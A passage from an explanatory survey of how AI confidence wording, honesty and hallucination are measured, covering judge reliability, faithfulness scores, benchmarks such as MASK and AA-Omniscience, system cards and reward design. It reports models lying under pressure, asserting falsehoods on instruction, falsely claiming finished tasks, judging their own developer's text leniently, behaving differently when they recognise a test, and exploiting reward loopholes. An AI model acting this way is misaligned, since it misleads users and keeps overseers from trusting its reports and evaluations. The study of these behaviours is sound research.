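Agreement also depends on which people researchers ask. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for the quality of 1,600 summaries with ratings from two groups of people. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts' ratings and at 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers' ratings. The crowdworkers' ratings were reliable, so random noise doesn't explain the gap. The study didn't test judgments of confidence, but a judge that matches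 linguists on confidence might similarly fail to match patients.

### What judge error does to a score

A correlation of 0.68 means that the judge's ratings account for 46% of the variation in human ratings, and at 0.51 they account for 26%. If the true correlation between perceived and internal confidence is 0.50, and the judge's errors are unrelated to internal confidence, a study would find a correlation of about 0.34 with the best judge in the table and 0.26 with the worst. Judge errors could therefore explain some of the weak relationships found in this field.

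Scores based on the size of the gap between worded and internal confidence behave differently, because random errors in either direction widen a small gap instead of canceling out. On the longer texts, Gani and colleagues' judge had a mean squared error of 0.038, or a typical error of about 0.19. Even a model whose wording matched its internal confidence perfectly would show an average gap of roughly 0.16. The errors mostly do cancel out for a model that is always far too confident, so a noisy judge makes good and bad models look more alike.

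A correlation can't reveal a constant bias. A judge that rated everything 0.2 too high could still correlate perfectly with people's ratings, but it would make every model look more overconfident than it is.

### Comparing wording with internal confidence

Yona and colleagues estimate internal confidence by sampling 20 more answers to the same question and taking the share that don't contradict the claim. They then score an answer's faithfulness as

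faithfulness = 1 − average over claims of |perceived confidence − internal confidence|.

A perfect match scores 1. Because a model that is usually sure can score well by always sounding certain, a second, adjusted score takes the average within each of ten bands of internal confidence and gives each band equal weight. A model that always sounds certain gets 0.5 on the adjusted score.

They tested five Gemini and GPT models on two sets of factual questions. Without special instructions, the models never hedged, even when their repeated answers disagreed, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking them to express uncertainty raised some scores. Gemini Ultra reached 0.70, the best result, and GPT-4 reached 0.63.

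The 0.5 baseline that Yona and colleagues use for wording that ignores internal confidence is too low for a model that hedges everything. If every answer sounded 50% sure, the model's average gap across the bands would be 0.25 and its score would be 0.75, higher than any model they tested. If it attached "likely" to every answer and readers took that as 70%, it would score 0.71. Gemini Ultra's 0.70 is therefore weak evidence that it hedged the right answers, and their plots show only a weak relationship between its wording and its confidence. Reporting the correlation between wording and confidence alongside the score would reveal blanket hedging.

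Liu and colleagues extended the comparison to 16 models and ten datasets and again found a poor match. Methods that calibrate confidence against accuracy mostly failed to improve the match and sometimes made it worse. Their method, MetaFaith, instructs the model to reflect on its confidence and express it in words. It improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and 83% of the time people preferred its answers to those from a simple request to express uncertainty. If the starting score was near 0.5, a 61% rise would bring it to about 0.8, which is higher than a model can score by hedging every answer.

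Gani and colleagues tried the same kind of instruction on reasoning models, which write out their working before answering, and it made almost no difference. They also found that training a model to reason can make it sound less sure without lowering its actual confidence. On graduate-level questions, the perceived confidence of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after such training, while an estimate of its confidence from its internal activity rose from 0.84 to 0.89. But they rated every step of the working, where phrases such as "wait, maybe" may be part of checking an idea rather than a way of telling the reader how sure the model is.

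The result also depends on how researchers estimate internal confidence. Across whole pieces of reasoning, perceived confidence had a rank correlation of 0.63 with an estimate based on token probabilities and 0.10 with one based on repeated sampling. Internal confidence may not be a single quantity, so a large gap between perceived confidence and one estimate doesn't establish that the wording conceals internal uncertainty.

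Zhang and colleagues measured "linguistic" confidence by having models rate their own confidence from 0 to 10, so the weak link they found between it and token probabilities is not evidence about hedging. The correlation was 0.135 for individual answers and rose to 0.48 when they averaged both measures within each combination of task, model and prompt. A model's average rating can therefore follow its average token probability even if its individual ratings are little help in deciding which answers to trust.

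Part of the reason is that many models used only a narrow range of high ratings, so the ratings did little to distinguish one answer from another. Adding approving or critical remarks to the prompt raised the ratings without bringing them closer to the token probabilities.

### Whether models use hedges consistently

A model might use hedges in its own way. If it said "perhaps" whenever it was 90% sure, people would misunderstand it, but someone who knew its habits could still recover its confidence. Liu and Cohan tested this by calculating the model's average internal confidence in the sentences containing each hedge. They tested 13 models on 11 datasets, instructing them to hedge precisely and use no more than one hedge per sentence.

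Within a dataset, these averages predicted the model's confidence in new sentences fairly well, with an average error between 0.08 and 0.16. When Liu and Cohan applied averages from one dataset to another, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. A dictionary of a model's hedges would therefore need rebuilding for each kind of task.

Hedges can be uninformative even when errors are low. Gemini 3.1 Pro had some of the lowest errors, but its average confidence was nearly the same for different hedges. The standard deviation of these averages was only 8% of their mean. If "probably" and "possibly" both go with about the same confidence, that confidence is easy to predict, but the reader learns very little from the choice of word.

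Most models' hedges ranked in a similar order across datasets, but much of this agreement came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Without the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. One small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was unaffected. For most models, whether a sentence is hedged is therefore a more reliable signal of confidence than which hedge it uses.

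### Readers in seven languages

Nearly all of this work is in English. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) had native speakers read 560 hedged answers, 80 in each of seven languages, and give a lower and an upper bound for how likely the AI seemed to think its answer was correct. After attention checks, each answer had seven to ten readers.

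The average range was 0.39 to 0.61 in English, 0.47 to 0.69 in Italian and 0.34 to 0.60 in Japanese. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher ratings to answers meant to sound very unsure, and Japanese speakers gave lower ratings to answers meant to sound very sure. A judge that matches English readers may therefore not match readers of other languages.

The readers may not account for all of the difference. GPT-5 mini wrote the hedged answers in each language, so its Italian hedges may have been stronger than its English ones. The attention checks removed anyone whose lower bound for a "high certainty" answer was below 40%, or whose upper bound for a "low certainty" answer was above 60%. Some of those people may have read carefully but interpreted the phrase differently.

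Terranova and colleagues then tested 23 versions of open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions per language. Confidence was best calibrated in English, and the difference was statistically significant for every other language except French. Calibration still differed by language after they controlled for accuracy. Across languages, token probabilities were the best calibrated source of confidence, followed by repeated sampling, wording and stated percentages.

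The order changed when some of the models answered without a list of options. Wording then had a calibration error of 0.49, compared with 0.54 for token probabilities. Both errors are very large, so wording's lower error is no reason to trust it.

### Faithfulness Divergence

A single rating doesn't show how much readers disagree. Two phrases may both average 70%, even though everyone reads one as roughly 70% and readers of the other split between 40% and 100%. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the readings with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve from 0 to 1. Its two parameters, α and β, give a mean of α / (α + β). Their sum, called the concentration, is higher when readers agree more.

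Their score, Faithfulness Divergence, measures how much the readings would have to change once the truth is known. If the claim is right, α goes up by 1, and if it is wrong, β goes up by 1. The score is

FD = (α + β) × KL(updated distribution ‖ original distribution),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. A lower score is better. Despite its name, the score compares wording with the facts, whereas Yona and colleagues use "faithfulness" for a match with internal confidence.

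When α and β are whole numbers and *n* is their sum, the formula for a wrong claim becomes

FD = *n* × [ln(*n* / β) − (1/(β + 1) + 1/(β + 2) + … + 1/*n*)].

For a right claim, α replaces β. Take a claim whose readings follow Beta(8, 2), with a mean of 0.80 and a concentration of 10:

- If the claim is wrong, FD = 10 × [ln 5 − (1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/10)] = 10 × (1.609 − 1.429) = 1.80.
- If it is right, FD = 10 × [ln 1.25 − (1/9 + 1/10)] = 10 × (0.223 − 0.211) = 0.12.

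Yeh and colleagues tested the score on four groups of answers from Llama 3.1 8B. For comparison, the table includes the Brier score averaged over the distribution of readings.

| Answers | Mean reading | Concentration | Faithfulness Divergence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, sound confident, readers agree | 0.812 | 25.8 | 2.932 | 0.681 |
| Right, sound unsure, readers agree | 0.448 | 6.0 | 0.550 | 0.348 |
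| Wrong, sound confident, readers disagree | 0.656 | 1.0 | 0.486 | 0.557 |
| Right, sound unsure, readers disagree | 0.433 | 1.0 | 0.392 | 0.442 |

They conclude that only their score puts the groups in the expected order. But that order follows from their own definition of surprise, and they didn't ask anyone how surprised they were. Oddly, the right answers in the second row score worse than the wrong answers in the third.

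The wrong answers that divided readers also sounded less confident, so disagreement explains only part of the drop from 2.932 to 0.486. Putting the group averages into the formula roughly separates the two effects. At a mean of 0.656, raising the concentration from 1.0 to 25.8 increases the score from 0.52 to 0.93. Raising the mean to 0.812 then increases it to 2.07.

### Whether the score rewards vagueness

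The next table applies the formula to four invented phrases. Its last column shows the average score if 80% of the claims are right.

| Readings | Mean | Concentration | If wrong | If right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(80, 20) | 0.80 | 100 | 1.98 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Beta(8, 2) | 0.80 | 10 | 1.80 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Beta(0.8, 0.2) | 0.80 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Beta(7, 3) | 0.70 | 10 | 1.08 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

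The first three phrases have the same mean, and the one readers disagree about most has the lowest score whether the claim is right or wrong. As the concentration approaches zero, so does the score. At that extreme, 80% of readers take the phrase as a firm yes and 20% as a firm no. If the claim is wrong, the phrase has badly misled 80% of readers, yet its score is close to perfect.

The problem arises because the formula treats disagreement between readers as doubt within each reader. For one person, a spread-out distribution means a weakly held belief that new evidence can easily change. But readers can disagree even when each is certain.

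For claims that are right 80% of the time, Beta(7, 3) also scores better on average than Beta(8, 2), even though such claims ought to sound 80% sure. The score therefore rewards sounding less confident than the evidence justifies. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that it is not a proper scoring rule, and they intend it as a diagnostic alongside calibration measures, not as a training target. Calculating a Brier score for each reader and averaging the results would discourage vague wording. For a wrong claim with a mean reading of 0.80, the average is 0.65 for Beta(8, 2) and 0.72 for the vaguer Beta(0.8, 0.2), where higher is worse.

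The "readers" in these experiments were three small language models, and each rated every answer three times. Their ratings correlated at 0.845 with human ratings on a separate benchmark, but their instructions included human readings of common hedges by the same researchers who made the benchmark. The correlation also measures agreement on how confident a statement sounds, not on how much people disagree about it, so the concentration figures remain unchecked.

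A few bluntly worded errors could also dominate an average. If all nine ratings of a wrong claim are 100%, the method uses Beta(9, 0.000001) and the claim scores about 119. If one of those ratings is 95% instead, the score falls to about 34.

### Rewriting answers to match their reliability

Yeh and colleagues also use readers' interpretations to correct an answer's wording. Their method has four steps.

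1. The model answers each question 20 times. The researchers group the answers by meaning and take one from the largest group.
2. They estimate the confidence of that answer from its wording, from token probabilities or from the share of the 20 answers in its group.
3. They correct the estimate with a formula fitted to the first 30% of the questions, where they know which answers were right. If μ is the mean of the original estimate, the corrected mean μ′ satisfies logit(μ′) = *w* × logit(μ) + *b*, where *w* and *b* are fitted numbers. The concentration stays the same.
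4. They find the five hedging phrases whose readings best match the corrected estimate, and another model uses them to rewrite the answer without changing its meaning.

They tested this on five open models and three sets of questions. The estimate based on the 20 answers worked best overall. It reduced Faithfulness Divergence by 66% on both TruthfulQA and the reading test SQuAD 2.0, and by 22% on the exam questions in MMLU. Calibration error, adapted to distributions of readings, fell by 45% on TruthfulQA, 59% on SQuAD 2.0 and 50% on MMLU. The method also did better than asking the model to hedge.

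The reductions in calibration error are stronger evidence than the reductions in Faithfulness Divergence, because excessive hedging can also lower the divergence. Both results depend on the same three small models, which rated the hedging phrases in advance and then scored the rewritten answers. If their ratings of "presumably" differ from people's, the method would choose the wrong phrase and the evaluation would not detect the error. Having people rate a sample of the rewritten answers would test for this.

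The rewriting changes only the tone. It might turn Reply A into "It may relieve anxiety", which is less overconfident, but it can't turn Reply A into Reply D. Because the correction comes from past accuracy, the new wording reflects how often such answers are right, whether or not the model itself is uncertain.

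## Comparing graded scores with true-or-false benchmarks

The table shows each supplement reply's verdict or score on the measures that can be applied to a single reply. The supplement doesn't work, the model's credence that it does is 0.20, and the reader's credence before the reply is 0.40. Lower numerical scores are better.

| Measure | A: "Yes, it relieves anxiety" | B: "In one trial, people who took it felt less anxious" | C: "It might help a little, I'm not sure" | D: "Probably not, the placebo group improved as much" |
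|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Fails | Passes | Passes or fails | Passes |
| SimpleQA | Incorrect | Not attempted | Not attempted or incorrect | Correct |
| MASK | Lie | Neither | Neither | Honest |
| Belief misalignment | +0.45 | +0.35 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| The same, measured from the model's credence | +0.45 | +0.35 | +0.05 | −0.15 |
| Gap between wording and facts | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
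| Gap between wording and internal confidence | 0.75 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Calibration scores and the Bullshit Index need many answers, so they have no row.

The measures disagree only on where Reply B ranks. Apart from ties, every row ranks D first, C second and A last among the other replies. Reply B ranks first by wording and third by its effect on the reader. TruthfulQA and the wording scores depend only on the reply's literal statement that people in one trial felt less anxious, which is true and which the model is nearly certain of. The listener scores are based on the claim the user asked about, and Reply B moves the reader's belief in that claim far in the wrong direction. SimpleQA and MASK graders also look for an answer to the user's question, but Reply B doesn't contain one, so it gets a neutral grade.

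The true-or-false tests have no mark for a reply like C, which leans slightly towards a false claim. The graded scores do, but they differ in how heavily they penalize it. The reply's wording is 0.35 from the facts, but its effect on the reader is only 0.05 because this reader already half believed the claim. The same words might move a more doubtful reader from 0.10 to 0.30, a score of +0.20.

Reply D gets full marks for being correct, but the word "probably" puts its wording 0.25 from the facts. The hedge is justified, so the gap between the wording and the model's internal confidence is much smaller.

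Reply A comes last on every measure, but on the three that depend on the model's belief, it does so only because the model's credence is low. If that credence were 0.90, Reply D would come last on all three instead.

### Benchmarks for misleading truths

In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 50 benchmarks by three ways of misleading people. Fabrication is producing false content. Omission is failing to give relevant true information. Pragmatic distortion is misleading people with true statements, through framing, emphasis or implication. Reply B involves both omission and distortion, since it leaves out the placebo group and implies that the supplement caused the improvement.

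All 50 benchmarks test fabrication, but only nine (18%) test omission. Three cover pragmatic distortion, but not as their main focus. WOLF, the Werewolf test described above, has a category for misdirection, ELEPHANT tests whether models go along with a user's framing of a situation without saying anything false, and PersuSafety covers unethical persuasion strategies.

Under the definition Shi and colleagues adopt, deception is output that systematically gives people false beliefs or keeps such beliefs in place. A model that regularly gave replies like B would be deceptive by this definition, but few of the benchmarks would detect it.

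The 18% may even overstate the coverage. AbstentionBench, which Shi and colleagues recommend as an example of how to test omission, tests whether a model declines to answer when it should. A model could do well on that and still leave out the placebo group. On the other hand, the survey doesn't cite Abdulhai and colleagues, whose belief misalignment score is designed to detect statements that are true but misleading.

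Omission is hard to score because someone has to decide what the reply should have included. The placebo result clearly belongs in an answer about the supplement, but it is less clear whether the trial's size, the dose, the side effects and the source of funding do too. Any reply of readable length leaves out most of these details. To score pragmatic distortion, someone has to judge what the reader would infer.

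With a listener score, the scorer doesn't have to list the missing facts. The scorer picks the conclusion that matters, in this case whether the supplement beats placebo, and measures whether the reader gets closer to the truth about it. But the result depends on the listener. The listener in Abdulhai and colleagues' equations would treat Reply B as an omission and stay at 0.40, so the reply would score 0. The ordinary reader in the example moves to 0.75, for a score of +0.35. A pharmacologist might notice that the reply makes no comparison with placebo, become suspicious and drop to 0.30, for a score of −0.10.

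We therefore have to decide who the listener is instead of what the speaker should have said. This is still an improvement if we know who will use the model, because we can measure how those people respond in an experiment, whereas experts would have to judge what a complete answer contains.

Neither approach explains why a model misled someone. Shi and colleagues give an example close to Reply A, in which a model tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model might lack accurate information, be agreeing with the user because its training rewarded agreement, or be trying to keep the user engaged. The words are the same in each case, so TruthfulQA and belief misalignment give the same result. Shi and colleagues recommend separating these explanations by varying the model's incentives, reading its reasoning, checking whether its actions match its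 stated intentions, and examining its internal activity.

### What TruthfulQA scores measure

TruthfulQA is meant to test whether a model avoids common misconceptions. The surface cues that Namjoo and colleagues found in its two-option version are enough to score 68.9%, so a model that scores 70% on that version scores barely higher than a method that doesn't understand the question.

Sources disagree about how well current models do on TruthfulQA. Shi and colleagues write that leading models still fall well short of people, but they cite the original TruthfulQA paper, whose best model was GPT-3. Haas and colleagues listed the test as saturated in 2025. The more recent assessment is more believable, so TruthfulQA is now of little use for judging which leading model is more truthful.

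A true-or-false benchmark is also a poor measure of honesty. Ren and colleagues found that most of the leading models they tested did well on truthfulness tests but were quite prone to lie under pressure. In their MASK results, Grok 2 and Llama 3.1 405B had almost equally accurate beliefs, so an accuracy test would have scored them about the same, but Grok 2 lied more than twice as often. Part of that gap arises because Llama more often gave an evasive answer or had no consistent belief, though it was also explicitly honest more often.

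The evidence that scoring the listener's beliefs improves on counting falsehoods is weaker. In the 60 conversations that people rated for deception, belief misalignment matched their ratings better than the falsehood count did, but the margins of error overlap.

### The case for true-or-false tests

Despite these problems, true-or-false tests are much cheaper to run than tests on human readers. Once someone has written the answer key, testing another model costs very little. Testing a single reply on human readers costs about $170 by the estimate above, and a developer may want to test thousands of replies every week.

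The results are also fairly precise. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error on a percentage score is at most about 3 percentage points. Belief misalignment scores come from far more than 1,000 conversations, but the evidence that they track deception comes from only 60 conversations.

Disputes over reference answers are also easier to settle, because a developer that thinks an answer is wrong can point to a source. Haas and colleagues improved SimpleQA in roughly this way, by correcting wrong answers in the original. Objections to listener scores and MASK scores are harder to resolve. A developer can say that the simulated listener was too gullible, or that its model was playing a role when it was tested on MASK.

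A true-or-false test also requires no theory of what a model believes. This matters more to a regulator or customer who wants to know how often a product is wrong than to a researcher who wants to understand deception.

Most graded scores, including calibration error and belief misalignment, still need an answer key, and if the key is wrong, the scores are wrong too. Only scores that compare a model's statements with its own belief or internal confidence avoid this problem.

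Graded scores add very little for some errors, such as fabricated citations, because a cited paper either exists or it doesn't. Shi and colleagues report that earlier studies found models fabricating between 6% and more than 90% of their citations. Counting the fake references is the obvious way to measure this.

When a test costs little to run, developers can easily repeat it until the result looks better. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) describes this as a known industry practice called "benchmaxxing", in which developers repeat an evaluation under different conditions to get the highest score. Graded scores would be at least as vulnerable, because a developer could also vary the simulated listener, its starting beliefs and the judge's prompt.

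### Penalties for wrong answers

Some benchmarks keep the answer key but change the marking. Kalai and colleagues, who argue that right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing, propose telling the model a confidence threshold *t* in advance. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points. If the model has a probability *q* of being right, its expected score from answering is

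*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t* / (1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. A model that wants the highest score should therefore answer only when it is more confident than the threshold.

At *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. A guess with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model scores higher by answering "I don't know."

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for an error | Expected score, 60% chance of being right | Expected score, 80% chance of being right |
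|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary marking) | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The last row matches the nine-point deduction that Wei and colleagues considered for SimpleQA.

A single threshold only tests whether the model knows which side of it an answer falls on. At *t* = 0.75, a model loses nothing by treating 76% and 99% confidence alike. Using many thresholds would fix this, and the result is a score that has already appeared above. Multiply each score by 1 − *t*, so that a right answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one costs *t*, and suppose that a model with confidence *p* answers whenever *t* is below *p*. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, it gets

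*p* − *p*²/2 if it is right, and −*p*²/2 if it is wrong.

This equals the Brier score multiplied by −½, plus a fixed bonus of ½ for each right answer. Penalty marking is therefore a coarse version of a proper scoring rule, and it doesn't require the model to give percentages.

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a widely cited benchmark with a penalty for errors. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, asks factual questions about business, law, health, software engineering and other fields, and the model has to answer from memory. Its main score is

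net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions.

The score runs from −100 to 100, and declining to answer counts as 0. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds, which is equivalent to setting a confidence threshold of 0.5. A second score, the hallucination rate, is the share of incorrect answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals.

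When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the first version in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above 0. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported soon afterwards that four of 40 models had positive scores, and Gemini 3 Pro had the highest, at 13. The table shows how the leaders have changed since then. Version 1.1, from October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

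| Standings | Highest net score | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, earlier in 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 33 | GPT-5.5, 57% | Grok 4.20, 17% |
| Version 1, after the September releases | GPT-6 Astra, 44 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% |
| Version 1.1, latest | Claude Fable 5.2, 67 | Claude Fable 5.2, 79% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 4% |

In the earliest of these standings, from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, each column has a different leader. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model but had a net score of only 20, which means it answered about 37% of the questions wrong. In the next set, also from *AA-Omniscience*, Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than GPT-6 Astra but finished a point behind because it made more errors.

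The hallucination rate has the same weakness as MASK's lying rate, because a very small model can do well on either by seldom committing itself. MiniCPM5-1B's 1% means that it almost never gave a wrong answer when it didn't know something, not that it was useful.

The net score can also hide how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining. Fable 5.2 leads because of its high accuracy, even though it is not good at abstaining. It got 79% right and scored 67, so it must have got about 12% wrong. That is about 57% of the 21% it didn't answer correctly, which is its hallucination rate.

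The ranking therefore depends heavily on the size of the penalty. With 3 points off for each error, Fable 5.2's answers would score about 43 instead of 67, and with 9 points off they would score about −29. Gemini 4 Carbon gives wrong answers to only 4% of the questions it doesn't get right, so with 9 points off it would overtake Fable 5.2 if its accuracy was above roughly 5%, which it almost certainly is. This assumes both models give the same answers, though they might decline more often if they knew about the heavier penalty. A threshold of 0.5 might suit trivia, but for medical questions a user would probably want a much stricter one.

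The benchmark's scores are very consistent. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991, and the average difference was 0.2 points. There is no sign that developers have gained much by training on the public questions.

However, penalties don't apply to statements that are true but misleading. Under these rules, Reply A would lose a point and Reply D would gain one, but Reply B would probably count as not attempted and lose nothing.

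Checklists come closer to solving that problem. OpenAI's HealthBench, which Artificial Analysis also runs, grades 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by physicians. Reply B would fail a criterion such as "mentions that the placebo group improved as much", and Reply D would pass it. This requires neither a simulated listener nor an estimate of the model's belief. But the physician has to anticipate the omission, and writing criteria for every question takes a lot of expert time. A reply can also meet every criterion and add something false. Artificial Analysis' version of the legal benchmark Harvey LAB therefore gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets all the criteria.

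### Measures in use in 2026

AI developers publish system cards that report their tests of new models. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes AA-Omniscience, MASK and a graded audit. In the audit, two investigator models each test Mythos 5.1 using about 2,100 sets of instructions, for a total of about 4,100 investigations. Each behaviour gets an average score of up to 10. One of the scored behaviours is "important omissions", defined as failing to mention facts that the user would clearly find important. Of the card's measures, this score is the most likely to catch Reply B.

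How Mythos 5.1 compares with other models depends on which of the three tests is used. On AA-Omniscience's public questions, it had a net score of 0.57 (on a scale from −1 to 1), slightly below Mythos 5's but within the margin of error. Its MASK honesty rate was lower than that of other recent Claude models. In the audit, however, it was somewhat more honest than its predecessors, mainly because it less often invented the contents of files and requests or falsely claimed to have finished a task.

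These results are compatible because the tests cover different situations. The MASK score fell because the model was willing, as described above, to assert low-harm falsehoods when instructed to, such as that the moon landing was faked. Most of the audit's honesty scores measure whether the model misleads users without being told to. Someone asking the model about a supplement would care more about the audit, while someone worried about companies using the model to spread falsehoods would care more about MASK.

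The audit is harder to trust than a test with an answer key because the choice of judge can favour one developer's models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 scores text more leniently when told that a Claude model wrote it, though by only 0.1 points out of 10.

A larger worry is that models behave differently when they think someone is testing them. In a separate analysis of the audit transcripts, Anthropic looked for internal signs that a model had recognised a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. It found strong signs in 35% of transcripts for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for its successor, Mythos 5.2. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card for Mythos 5.2 gives little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Tests of factual knowledge are probably less affected because, although recognising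 a test might make a model decline more often, it can't supply a fact the model doesn't know.

None of the tests in the Mythos 5.1 card's honesty section compares stated confidence with accuracy. However, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" in an exercise with teams of scientists. The model overestimated the novelty of ideas that were only minor variations on existing work. There is no answer key for novelty, so ordinary calibration scores would miss this kind of overconfidence.

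OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes results from an internal hallucination benchmark, but Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the card gives "barely any details" about it, not even the number of test items. Without those details, outsiders can't repeat the test or judge its precision, so it lacks the main advantages of a true-or-false benchmark.

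According to Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5*, OpenAI tested an earlier model for hallucinations on real conversations that users had flagged. Real conversations represent everyday use better than trivia questions do. But users can only flag problems they notice, and a reader misled by Reply B has no reason to flag it.

Google DeepMind's headline factuality result for Gemini 3 Pro in 2025 was its SimpleQA Verified score. Wider surveys of the field also include true-or-false results. Under factuality and truthfulness, for example, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* covers AA-Omniscience and the Hughes leaderboard, which checks whether models' summaries stick to the source text.

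Fact-checkers have taken a broader approach. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the UK charity put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff then marked the repeated answers to 22 of them by hand, on topics ranging from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. They used five criteria:

- **Factuality:** whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
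- **Transparency:** whether the chatbot expresses uncertainty and cites good sources.
- **Timeliness:** whether the information is current.
- **Consistency:** whether the chatbot gives much the same answer on different days and to different wordings.
- **Civic responsibility:** whether answers on democratic issues are balanced and avoid spreading misinformation.

None of the chatbots repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive civic questions, so they would probably have done well on a test like TruthfulQA. But some presented outdated policies or figures as current, and several gave a single answer to questions where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Such an answer may be accurate for someone in London but wrong for someone in Glasgow, and a checker with one reference answer could easily mark it correct.

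Repeating the questions daily also showed that some answers changed from day to day, which a benchmark that uses each question once can't detect. Marking answers by hand limits the scale, though. Twenty-two questions are enough to show that these problems exist, but too few to rank the chatbots reliably.

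## Training a model on a graded score

A developer can use a graded score to train a model not to mislead people. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many replies, a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Scoring errors matter much more in training than in evaluation. A score that misjudges one reply in fifty can still rank models fairly well, because an ordinary model has no particular tendency to write such replies. But if the misjudged replies score well, training makes them more common, and they may eventually make up most of what the model writes.

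### Belief misalignment as a reward

Abdulhai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the house-seller task. They began with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example conversations. They then applied algorithms that rewarded success at the task, low belief misalignment or both. They trained on about 9,700 dialogue pairs and tested on 2,400 others. The table shows the main results, with KTO, REINFORCE and PPO referring to training algorithms.

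| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, rewarding task success only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, rewarding low misalignment only | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| REINFORCE, rewarding low misalignment only | 0.41 | 0.20 |
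| PPO, rewarding low misalignment only | 0.40 | 0.11 |

PPO reduced deception from 0.49 for the instruction-tuned model to 0.11, which is the paper's headline figure of a 77.6% reduction. Task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40, which Abdulhai and colleagues don't consider a significant sacrifice. The model trained with KTO for task success alone also ended at 0.40, so the training itself seems to have produced worse sellers, and honesty may not have caused the loss. Supervised fine-tuning on filtered conversations halved misalignment with almost no loss of task reward.

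The reward and the final test used the same measure, so it is hard to say how much more honest the PPO model became. The October 2025 paper gives no other score for the trained models, although the researchers had already built a deception count and a falsehood count. It also reports no human ratings of the trained models' conversations.

The length of those conversations is also worth checking. Belief misalignment is a score per message, so a seller who corrects three of the buyer's beliefs scores −3 in one message and −0.5 in six. If the published scores are a linear rescaling of the usual raw range, 0.11 corresponds to about −0.84, and a seller who corrected two or three beliefs would need to do so in about three messages to get that score. House conversations normally had about 12 messages, probably half of them from the seller. A short conversation can be honest, but shortening it lowers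 the score without making the buyer any better informed.

### Rewards that depend on a listener

Band and colleagues also used a simulated listener in training, but they tested the result on other readers. Their method has three steps.

1. Llama 2 7B writes many paragraphs in answer to the same request, and a larger model summarises them, turning agreement into confidence. If 90% of the paragraphs name the band Alt-J and 5% name Blur, the summary states roughly those chances. The researchers then train Llama to write such summaries directly.
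2. They train two small models to act together as a reader. One lists the possible answers it finds in a paragraph, and the other gives each answer a probability. Both learn from the forecasts of a larger simulated reader.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards Llama for paragraphs that lead this reader to the correct answer.

The reward in the third step is

log *f*(*y*) − λ × |1 − sum of all *f*| − β × (drift from the step 1 model),

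where *f*(*y*) is the probability that the reader gives to the correct answer. The λ term closes a loophole, because the small reader's probabilities don't have to add up to 1. Without it, a paragraph that left the reader 90% sure of each of two rival answers would earn log 0.9 = −0.11 if either was right. An honest 50–50 paragraph would earn −0.69. Even with λ at 1, the first paragraph drops to −0.91, and Band and colleagues set λ above 1. The β term keeps the model's writing close to what it was before reinforcement learning, which limits how far it can adapt to the small reader's mistakes.

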